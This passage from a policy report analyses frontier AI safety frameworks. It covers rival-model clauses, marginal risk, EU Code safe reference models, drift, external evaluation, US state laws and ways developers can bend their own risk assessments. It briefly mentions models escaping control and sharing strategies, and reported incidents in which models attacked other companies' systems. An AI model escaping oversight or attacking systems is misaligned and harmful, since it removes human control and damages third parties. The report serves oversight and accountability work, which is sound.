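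| Google DeepMind | It may lower its security level if similarly capable public models have weaker security | None in the clause |
| Meta | A model reaches the critical threshold only if the catastrophe would not occur without that particular model | None in the clause |
| Microsoft | It considers the help a model gives beyond available tools, including downloadable models | None in the clause |
| Amazon | It considers the help a model gives beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models | None in the clause |

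OpenAI's conditions are the strictest. Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses apply after a model has reached a threshold, so the company has to decide openly to relax a requirement. Meta's comparison is part of the threshold itself. If two companies release equally dangerous models, neither model is essential to the catastrophe, so under a literal reading of Meta's definition neither reaches the critical threshold. Meta would not have to announce a relaxation, because its rules would not have required stronger measures. Williams and colleagues note that it's unclear how Meta applies the definition.

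Only Anthropic and OpenAI justified their approach in any detail. Anthropic argued that it would add only a little risk in such a case, and OpenAI argued that a reckless rival limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. None of the frameworks mentions the disadvantage of falling behind, though Williams and colleagues think companies may also be considering this.

Anthropic's clause is from a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026, and rivals' behaviour affects much more of the new version. OpenAI's clause is in Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which it does not appear to have replaced.

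Google DeepMind had changed its wording by the time of the study. Under the older wording, according to the Forum's report, Google could adjust its security levels if a model was no more capable than widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The September 2025 version uses public models with weaker security as the comparison. The older wording at least required the company to consider whether the other models had done harm. Google also removed a line that made its adoption of the framework's protocols depend on what other organisations did.

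Alaga and Chen's criticism that baselines are unclear still seems fair for the wording Meta, Microsoft and Amazon used in 2025, since "existing tools" keep changing. Anthropic was clearer in mid-2025. According to the Forum, it used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess a model before safeguards, and considered rivals only when deciding which safeguards to require.

For companies that follow the EU Code, the AI Office has since restricted clauses of this kind to exceptional cases.

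### Why an equal model can still add risk

Return to the rival that offers an unsafeguarded model with u = 3. If all 20 groups already use it, the yearly risk is 0.006, and an equally capable second model adds nothing as long as the groups attack no more often than before. But suppose the second model is easier to get and use, and two groups that would not otherwise have attacked now try once a year. They add:

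2 × 3/10,000 = 0.0006

That is one and a half times the developer's share, even though the model is no more capable than its rival. If the developer had kept 90 per cent safeguards, the same two attempts would have added 0.00024.

Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold if weaker safeguards on a second model are to leave the risk of misuse unchanged, and they doubt all three:

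- Attackers must know about the rival's dangerous model. If two of the 20 groups don't, and start using the developer's model instead, they add 2 × 2/10,000 = 0.0004, the developer's whole share.
- Attackers must be able to switch to the rival's model easily. A downloadable model may need expensive computers and technical skill, while a well-known commercial chatbot needs only an account.
- Using both models together must give attackers no extra help. If the two models combined raised u from 3 to 4 for all 20 groups, they would add 0.002, five times the share.

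For harms that don't involve an attacker, the argument from availability is much weaker. A chatbot that gives dangerous health advice harms its own users, and a second such chatbot with a million other users harms more people regardless of the first. Williams and colleagues make the same point about loss of control. If two models each have a 1 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly double that for a single model, and if several escaped, they might interact or share strategies.

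Marginal risk can also look smallest when the total risk is greatest. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2 per cent, and without any one of the developers it would still be 96 per cent. Each developer can therefore claim to add only 3.2 percentage points. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* objects to marginal risk as an institution, arguing that it justifies taking unacceptable risks. The objection is fair when marginal risk is used alone and the total may already be intolerable, but it goes too far for small risks from separate sources, because their marginal contributions add up to almost the total.

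A rival's model may also be withdrawn from the market. The developer's unsafeguarded model would then be the only source of help, and it would add 0.004 a year compared with a world without AI, ten times the share, although the model itself had not changed. The developer could restore the safeguards if it ran the model on its own servers, but not if it had published the weights.

### Judging a competitor's model

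Before relaxing its safeguards, a developer would have to show that a rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks don't explain how a company would show any of this.

Companies find it hard to judge even their own models. Anthropic had full access to Claude Opus 4 but could not tell whether it had crossed the company's capability threshold. To judge a rival's model, Anthropic would have to rely largely on ordinary user accounts and published reports, which may use different tests or exaggerate the results. It could also miss safeguards the rival keeps secret, such as monitoring whose effects are visible only when someone persistently misuses an account.

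A company that overrates a rival's capabilities, or underrates its safeguards, wrongly concludes that its own safeguards make little difference, which makes it easier to relax them. Commercial pressure also encourages companies to do so. Joint testing would help correct these misjudgments, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models, but the rival most likely to trigger a clause allowing this is probably also the least likely to cooperate.

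A developer that relaxes its safeguards may also become liable for the harm that follows, because by adopting them it admitted that it foresaw the risk. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause the disease. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all five liable. The brief doesn't include a full legal analysis and wasn't formally peer reviewed.

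### Safe reference models in the EU Code

Samwald and colleagues set out the Code's version of the comparison in Appendix 2 of the Safety and Security chapter, which lets a provider treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a "safe reference model" for a particular systemic risk.

A safe reference model must meet three conditions:

- It went on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk procedure with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report.
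- The provider knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the provider's own models, and for others only if the provider has all the information it would need to assess them fully, including the weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must not create materially different scenarios for harm. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The provider must also know of no difference, such as in safeguards, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and it must leave a safety margin wide enough to account for what it doesn't know. Copies of the Code differ on the benchmarks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced on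 a website about the AI Act, requires benchmarks that cover both general abilities and those specific to the risk, which is stricter than requiring "relevant" ones.

A provider that meets these tests gets less outside scrutiny. It doesn't need independent evaluators for that risk before release or have to give them free access afterwards, and it may skip publishing a summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider may also skip the six-monthly update. It still has to estimate the risk, apply its acceptance criteria and put appropriate safeguards in place. The appendix therefore permits much less than the company clauses, which can allow weaker safeguards. Few companies could rely on the appendix by citing a rival's closed model, because they would not know enough about that model.

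### Whether the Code allows drift

The appendix limits drift between two models but doesn't clearly limit it across a series of models. A provider could compare model B with model A, then use B as the reference for model C. B can be a reference only if it has completed the full risk procedure, and it is unclear whether B qualifies if it skipped parts of the procedure because it was similar to A. If it does, minor increases could add up from one model to the next.

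A model with u = 3 behind 90 per cent safeguards adds exactly the developer's share of 0.0004. If ten successors each raise u by 5 per cent, the last has u of about 4.9 and adds about 0.00078, nearly twice the share. A provider with a numerical tolerance would find the problem at the first successor, which adds 0.00043, but one whose only criterion is that a new model resembles an accepted one might never find it, and no outside evaluator would have to check. Comparing every successor with the original model instead of its immediate predecessor would prevent this.

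If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. Suppose testers discover that the reference and its successor both have a u of 11, not 3, behind 90 per cent safeguards. The successor then adds 0.002 a year, or 0.001 over six months, which is two and a half times the share for a whole year. But the six months apply only to the skipped work. The Code separately obliges the provider to act if the risk is no longer acceptable, even before the six months are up.

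The Code also exempts a model from its entire security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one they could download. This is the only place where Williams and colleagues think the Code seems to permit comparison with competitors, and they find its position on safety mitigations less clear.

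The exemption has no fixed date, so more models qualify every time someone publishes a stronger one. It also doesn't require the downloadable model to be safe, so one careless release could end the security duty for every weaker model on the market. Theft should add little risk if the stolen model is worse at everything. But a model can be weaker in general and better at biology, and the text doesn't specify how to compare the two models. A cautious provider would claim the exemption only if the downloadable model were better at every dangerous ability. The safety commitment still applies, so the provider can't drop its filters.

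### Trains and artificial hips

European transport regulators have long judged new systems by comparing them with existing ones. Under the French principle *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A new railway signalling system may be worse in one respect if it is at least as safe overall.

None of the ten releases in the example would pass this rule, because it allows no increase in risk and each release is slightly more dangerous than the last. Its baseline is also existing railways whose safety record people can examine and whose risk regulators have accepted. No regulator has accepted the risk of a rival's model without safeguards, so being no worse than that model is a much weaker assurance. However, the railway rule does not limit total risk, since ten equally safe lines have more accidents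 between them than one.

US medical device law shows what can happen without a fixed reference. Since 1976, the makers of many moderate-risk devices have been able to sell a new product by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. They usually don't need a clinical trial. The older device may have reached the market the same way, so the comparisons form long chains.

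DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, recalled its ASR artificial hips in 2010, after about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. One version, the ASR XL, had entered the US market through this route without a clinical trial. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Brent Ardaugh and colleagues traced its chain of equivalence claims back through 95 devices over more than five decades. Each claim could be reasonable even though the last hip had little in common with the first ones.

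In 2011, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine recommended replacing the route. It argued that similarity to an older device doesn't show safety unless the older device was itself shown to be safe. The committee didn't conclude that many of the cleared devices were dangerous, and one failed hip implant can't show how often chains of comparisons lead to unsafe devices. The case is good evidence that drift can go unnoticed for decades, but weak evidence about how fast it happens.

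The Code avoids some of these problems. A reference model released since July 2025 must have passed a full assessment, whereas an older device could serve as a reference without one. In the United States, a recalled device can also remain a valid reference if its maker withdrew it voluntarily, while the Code has its six-month rule. But like the device rules, the Code does not clearly require comparison with the start of the chain.

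### Four remedies

A fixed baseline stops the drift in the ten-release example at the second step. The Forum objects that it could handicap careful developers if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. The second objection is easier to answer. Suppose attempts double from 20 to 40 a year because of a war. If the baseline stayed at the old risk of 0.002, the developer would be held responsible for an extra 0.002, even if its model helped nobody. The developer should instead compare the risk with its model to today's risk without AI, which is now 0.004. The baseline should hold constant which AI counts as already available and let everything else change. This gets harder every year because analysts will have less recent evidence of attacks without AI.

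A cap on total risk would also count the risk that other companies add. In the example, the rival's unsafeguarded model uses up the cyber tolerance of 0.004 by itself, so a strict cap would stop every other developer while the rival carried on. A cap therefore needs a regulator that can act against the rival. Under a company clause, the same situation gives other developers a reason to lower their safeguards. Limits that tighten as the total rises, like those for US nuclear plants, would be less abrupt than a strict cap.

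Public notice takes little effort, and OpenAI has already promised it. Other companies and regulators could then dispute the claim that a rival is as dangerous. But notice can also spread the problem if competitors take it as a sign that they may relax too, and notices can be incomplete. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to developers' frameworks, describes a company that announced a new schedule for its Risk Reports without mentioning that it had dropped a fourfold increase in effective compute as a trigger for a full assessment. A useful notice would name the rival's model, the baseline and the estimated increase in risk, and would appear before the change so that a regulator had time to respond.

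A duty to keep equal safeguards is less strict than it sounds. The Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards as stringent as the current "ecosystem baseline" and share enough information to make that possible. If the baseline is the weakest developer's standards, a single careless company sets it for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival has a similar problem. If the rival's safeguards remove 40 per cent of the increase, a developer with u = 3 could drop from 90 to 41 per cent and still keep the promise. Its model would then add about 0.0024 compared with a world without AI, six times its share.

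The fixed baseline is the most useful of the four for a single company, because it needs no regulator and no information about competitors. A company could use it to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and use the comparison with its last model only to decide how much to retest. If the company still wants an exception because of a rival's model, an outside body should approve the exception, which should lapse as soon as the rival withdraws that model or fixes its safeguards. A company that plans to publish its model's weights should not be able to claim the exception, because it could not withdraw them when the exception lapsed.

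## Recording, checking and revising the decision

An exception that lapses when a rival fixes its safeguards works only if the company has recorded which rival it meant and what it assumed. The other steps of a hybrid framework also need a written record. A reviewer who sees only the words "risk acceptable" can't tell whether the company followed its own rules or wrote them after seeing the results.

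### What a complete record contains

The EU Code requires providers to give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. The table compares a complete record with the measures that govern the Model Report. The entries describe the model in Case A after its developer restricted it to vetted customers, and all the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry in the example | Where the Code covers it |
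|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | The model may add at most 0.0004 to the yearly chance of a EUR 1 billion cyber-attack | No figure required; Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification |
| Allocation | 40 per cent of 1 point for cyber offence, divided among ten models | Not required |
| Capability threshold | At u = 3, safeguards must remove 90 per cent of the increase | Tiers go in the provider's framework; test results under Measure 7.3 |
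| Estimate | Median 0.00004, mean 0.00011 | Measure 7.3, but words are enough |
| Safety margin | Safeguards of 95 per cent, enough for a true u of up to 5 | Measure 7.2 |
| Baseline | A world without AI | Required only for a comparison with a safe reference model (Measure 7.3) |
| Precedence rule | The model must pass both tests | Not required, though Measure 7.2 covers how the provider decided |
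| Disagreement and resolution | With open access the mean was 0.00053, so the developer restricted access | Not required |
| Conditions for reversal | Safeguards below 90 per cent, u above 5, or more than 15 attempts a year by groups with access | Measure 7.2 |

With the allocation missing, nobody can tell whether 0.0004 is a tenth of the cyber risk that the developer thinks society should accept or all of it. A reader who isn't told about the disagreement would see a model that passed both tests comfortably and might not realise how much depends on the vetting.

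In other respects the Code requires more than the table contains. Measure 7.1 covers the model's versions, how people use it and how the provider intends it to behave. Measure 7.3 requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that outsiders can judge the scoring. It also requires the provider to compare the risk with safeguards to the risk when testers have fully drawn out the model's abilities. In the example, safeguards reduce the median twentyfold, from 0.0008 to 0.00004. Measure 7.4 covers external evaluators' reports. Under Measure 7.5, the provider reports anything that changes the wider risk landscape, such as a training method that makes a model's reasoning harder to read.

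The provider may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the provider is acting in good faith. In that case, the provider must send an interim report without delay, but it only has to include the contents of Measures 7.2 and 7.5. The AI Office could therefore receive the provider's argument at launch and wait up to three weeks for the test results that support it.

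Samwald and colleagues also require providers to record their key risk decisions and show the record to the AI Office on request. A company that wants this record to be complete can add the missing items.

### A safety case that holds both verdicts

A safety case can explain why the listed entries add up to an acceptable risk, which the list alone doesn't do. It is an argument with a main claim supported by further claims and evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives it four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope within which the argument holds. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

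Their sample case already resembles a hybrid framework. Its objective is to keep the model within a risk tolerance of less than a one-in-10-million yearly chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The supporting argument is that the model doesn't cross certain capability red lines. The developer must also justify those lines by showing that a model below them stays within the tolerance. The case expires once the model has improved by more than an agreed buffer, for example through further training with over 10 per cent of the original compute.

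In the cyber-attack example, the top claim would be that the model adds no more than 0.0004 a year. Two claims would support it:

- The safeguards are as strong as the capability threshold requires.
- The mean of the risk estimate is within the share.

A model must pass both tests before release if the argument needs both claims, but only one if either claim is enough. The structure of the argument therefore contains the precedence rule, and a reviewer can check the rule without reading the calculations. With open access, the model in Case A satisfies the claim about safeguards but not the one about the mean, so an argument that needs both claims fails. A diagram of the argument would also show that the same measurement of u supports both claims.

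Safety cases are much weaker against hazards that nobody has thought of. In Case B, the estimate supports its claim only if it excludes theft, so the conclusion could be wrong even if every other step of the argument were sound. A developer can add a claim that its list of scenarios is complete enough, supported by incident records and a search by outsiders, but a thorough search doesn't prove that nothing is missing. A tidy argument may even make reviewers less likely to look for missing scenarios. Buhl and colleagues cite critics who say that safety cases give a false sense of assurance, and acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

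A developer should ask a separate team to argue that the model is unsafe, and should reserve part of the risk tolerance to cover unforeseen routes to harm.

### External evaluators and the AI Office

The Code requires independent external evaluators, as well as the provider's own staff, to test a model before release. The evaluators may not depend on the provider financially or let it control their conclusions. They need enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most tests, and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A provider may go without external evaluators only if the model qualifies for the exemption for models similar to a safe reference model, or if the provider searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

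After release, the provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access for further testing. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

External evaluators can check the two inputs that depend on the model, u and the strength of the safeguards. They have no particular duty to check the 20 attempts a year, the 1 in 10,000 chance of success or the tolerance. If anyone checks those, it will be the AI Office. A provider that wants a full outside review has to commission one.

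The AI Office used its new powers within a month of receiving them. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some of its first requests for information, in August 2026, asked developers about safety, security, external testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test a model itself. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, who may know about a dropped scenario that no document mentions.

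In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the incidents in which their models had attacked other companies' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that both companies had filed incident reports, but that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to Uuk, the Commission also wanted to know how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response, which amounts to asking whether they had reopened their earlier decisions.

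Fines can reach EUR 15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above EUR 500 million, so a company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could be fined up to EUR 600 million. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, so companies would have good reason to keep their records for at least ten years.

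No fine appears to have followed by early December 2026. Virkkunen told ECO that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations are possible. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to go further if necessary, up to imposing fines and removing models from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify those claims.

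### Three US state laws

In July 2026, Illinois became the third US state to regulate frontier developers, after California with SB 53 and New York with the RAISE Act. Its law, SB 315, is similar to the other two in most ways, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophe with the same figures as California: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A large developer must publish a framework that describes the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, but it chooses those thresholds itself. The risk has to be "foreseeable and material", and the bill sets no probability for "material". The developer in the example may add a risk of one in 2,500 a year, and lawyers could reasonably disagree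 about whether that is material. California's and New York's laws don't appear to set a tolerated probability either. All three states define how severe a catastrophe must be but leave companies to decide what probability of one is tolerable.

The Illinois definition covers a cyber-attack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight or evades control during it. In the example, criminal groups direct the attack themselves and use the model as a tool, so much of that risk could fall outside the law. The definition also omits harmful manipulation, one of the EU Code's four specified risks.

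The bill is stricter about baselines than many company policies. A developer may disregard the risk from information that people can already get in a similar form, but only if they can get it from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). For example, the developer could cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot.

Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit. New York requires only one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply, according to WTOP News. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but the duty to hire an auditor starts in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the result. It gets access to unredacted documents. It reports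 on internal controls and on any material departure from the law's requirements, which include following the developer's own framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

Auditors can check a company's compliance more reliably when its framework is precise. If the framework says the mean must stay below 0.0004, an auditor can check that against the company's records, but if it only promises to keep risk "acceptable", the auditor has to decide what that means. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reported a similar objection from TechNet, an industry group, that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The objection is fair, and it is also an argument for clear criteria. But as in California, companies have a reason to stay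 vague, because Illinois can fine them for breaking their own frameworks, by up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois will also receive summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from developers' internal use of their models, normally every three months. From 2029, the state agency will publish a yearly report on incidents containing only anonymised, combined information, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Researchers could use it to check assumptions about how often incidents happen, but not a particular company's decision.

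### How companies can bend a framework

A company can keep every rule in its framework and still get the answer it wants by changing an input to one of them. The table lists six ways to do this in the example, each with a sign that a reviewer could look for.

| What the company does | Effect in the example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts the estimate until it is just under the tolerance | Cutting the expected attempts in Case A from 20 to 14 lowers the mean from 0.00053 to 0.00037 | An input changed without new evidence |
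| Loosens a threshold near release | Requiring 80 per cent safeguards at u = 3, not 90, doubles the permitted added risk to 0.0008 | The change is dated between the main tests and the launch |
| Drops a scenario | Leaving out theft in Case B lowers the mean from 0.00085 to 0.00032 | The risk falls although the model, safeguards and threat are the same |
| Switches the statistic | Case A has a median of 0.0002 and a mean of 0.00053 | The company reports a different figure from last time |
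| Switches the baseline | An unsafeguarded model with u = 3 adds 0.004 compared with no AI, and nothing compared with an equal rival | The comparison case is more recent than last time |
| Counts one margin twice | The company raises a measured u of 2 to 3 to allow for weak tests, and also cites this as its allowance for failing safeguards | One allowance appears under two kinds of uncertainty |

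The last of these is easy to miss because the record seems to contain two margins. Suppose the true u is 3, so the tests really were that weak, and the safeguards remove 85 per cent of the increase instead of the 90 per cent that the company measured. The model then adds 0.0006, one and a half times its share, because the margin covers only the error in u and not the error in the safeguards.

None of these signs proves bad faith. A developer that adds safeguards only until the model passes will honestly end up just under the tolerance every time. New evidence may justify a late change to a threshold, and a scenario may disappear because someone has fixed the flaw behind it. The reviewer should ask what the developer learned between the old figure and the new one, and whether it would still have changed the figure if the change had made the result less favorable. A developer whose corrections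 all lower the estimated risk deserves much closer scrutiny than one whose corrections sometimes raise it.

These checks depend on dates, and the Code requires one on every new version of a provider's framework. Illinois gives developers 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it, so the public might not learn of a looser threshold until after the launch. A company could answer most suspicions by giving an outside body a dated copy of its thresholds, statistic, baseline and precedence rule before the main tests begin.

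### When to reopen the decision

Measure 7.6 obliges a provider to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. If the provider deliberately changes a model, for example by giving it new tools, it must finish the full risk procedure before releasing the change. For other causes, it must do so within "a reasonable amount of time". The provider must normally update the Model Reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

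Apart from these deadlines, four kinds of event should reopen the decision in the example.

Measure 7.6 also covers near misses and incidents involving similar models, so it can cover an attack through a rival's model. Providers must normally report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, a serious cyber-security breach within five days and a death within ten days. After an attack, the company should also check whether it followed a route in its risk model. If it didn't, the list of scenarios is incomplete for every model that relies on it.

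Suppose better elicitation tools show that the model's u is 6. The threshold then requires safeguards of 96 per cent, and the model has 95, so it fails. The mean rises only to about 0.00027 because few groups have access, so the model still passes the risk criterion. The two results conflict again, and under the developer's rule the model can't stay on the market in its present form.

A competitor's new model can make the developer's own model more dangerous if attackers combine the two. It may also show that similar models can have a capability that testers failed to find. The Code doesn't list a competitor's release among its examples, but it does cover developments that suggest an assessment is materially inaccurate. Under a fixed baseline, a competitor's release isn't a reason to relax safeguards.

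**Weakened safeguards.** If somebody publishes a trick that cuts the safeguards' effectiveness from 95 to 85 per cent, the model matches Case B, which fails the threshold. The developer should restrict the model while it repairs the filter, because the trick could spread before the company finishes a new assessment.

A provider must also review the framework at least every 12 months, starting from when it puts a model on the market. It must assess whether its processes are still adequate and list any times it failed to follow them, with the reasons. This list would help an outside reviewer, because a company that has never recorded a departure from its framework may not be looking for them.

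### Ten questions for a reviewer

1. How much harm, over what period and in what territory, does the tolerance cover, and who approved it?
2. What total does the tolerance come from, and how many other models did the company assume would share it?
3. Did the company fix its thresholds and precedence rule before it saw the main test results?
4. Who outside the company measured the model's abilities, and did they have the version with the fewest safeguards?
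5. How well do the safeguards hold against determined people who try many times, and against theft of the weights?
6. Which routes to harm does the estimate include, and which has the company removed since its last assessment?
7. Did the company compare the mean, the median or an upper percentile with the tolerance, and did it use the same one last time?
8. What is the baseline, and would the model still pass against a world without AI?
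9. Which error does each safety margin cover, and is there one for the tests, one for later improvements and one for the safeguards?
10. Did the threshold and the estimate ever disagree, how did the company settle it, and has anything happened since that would reverse the decision?
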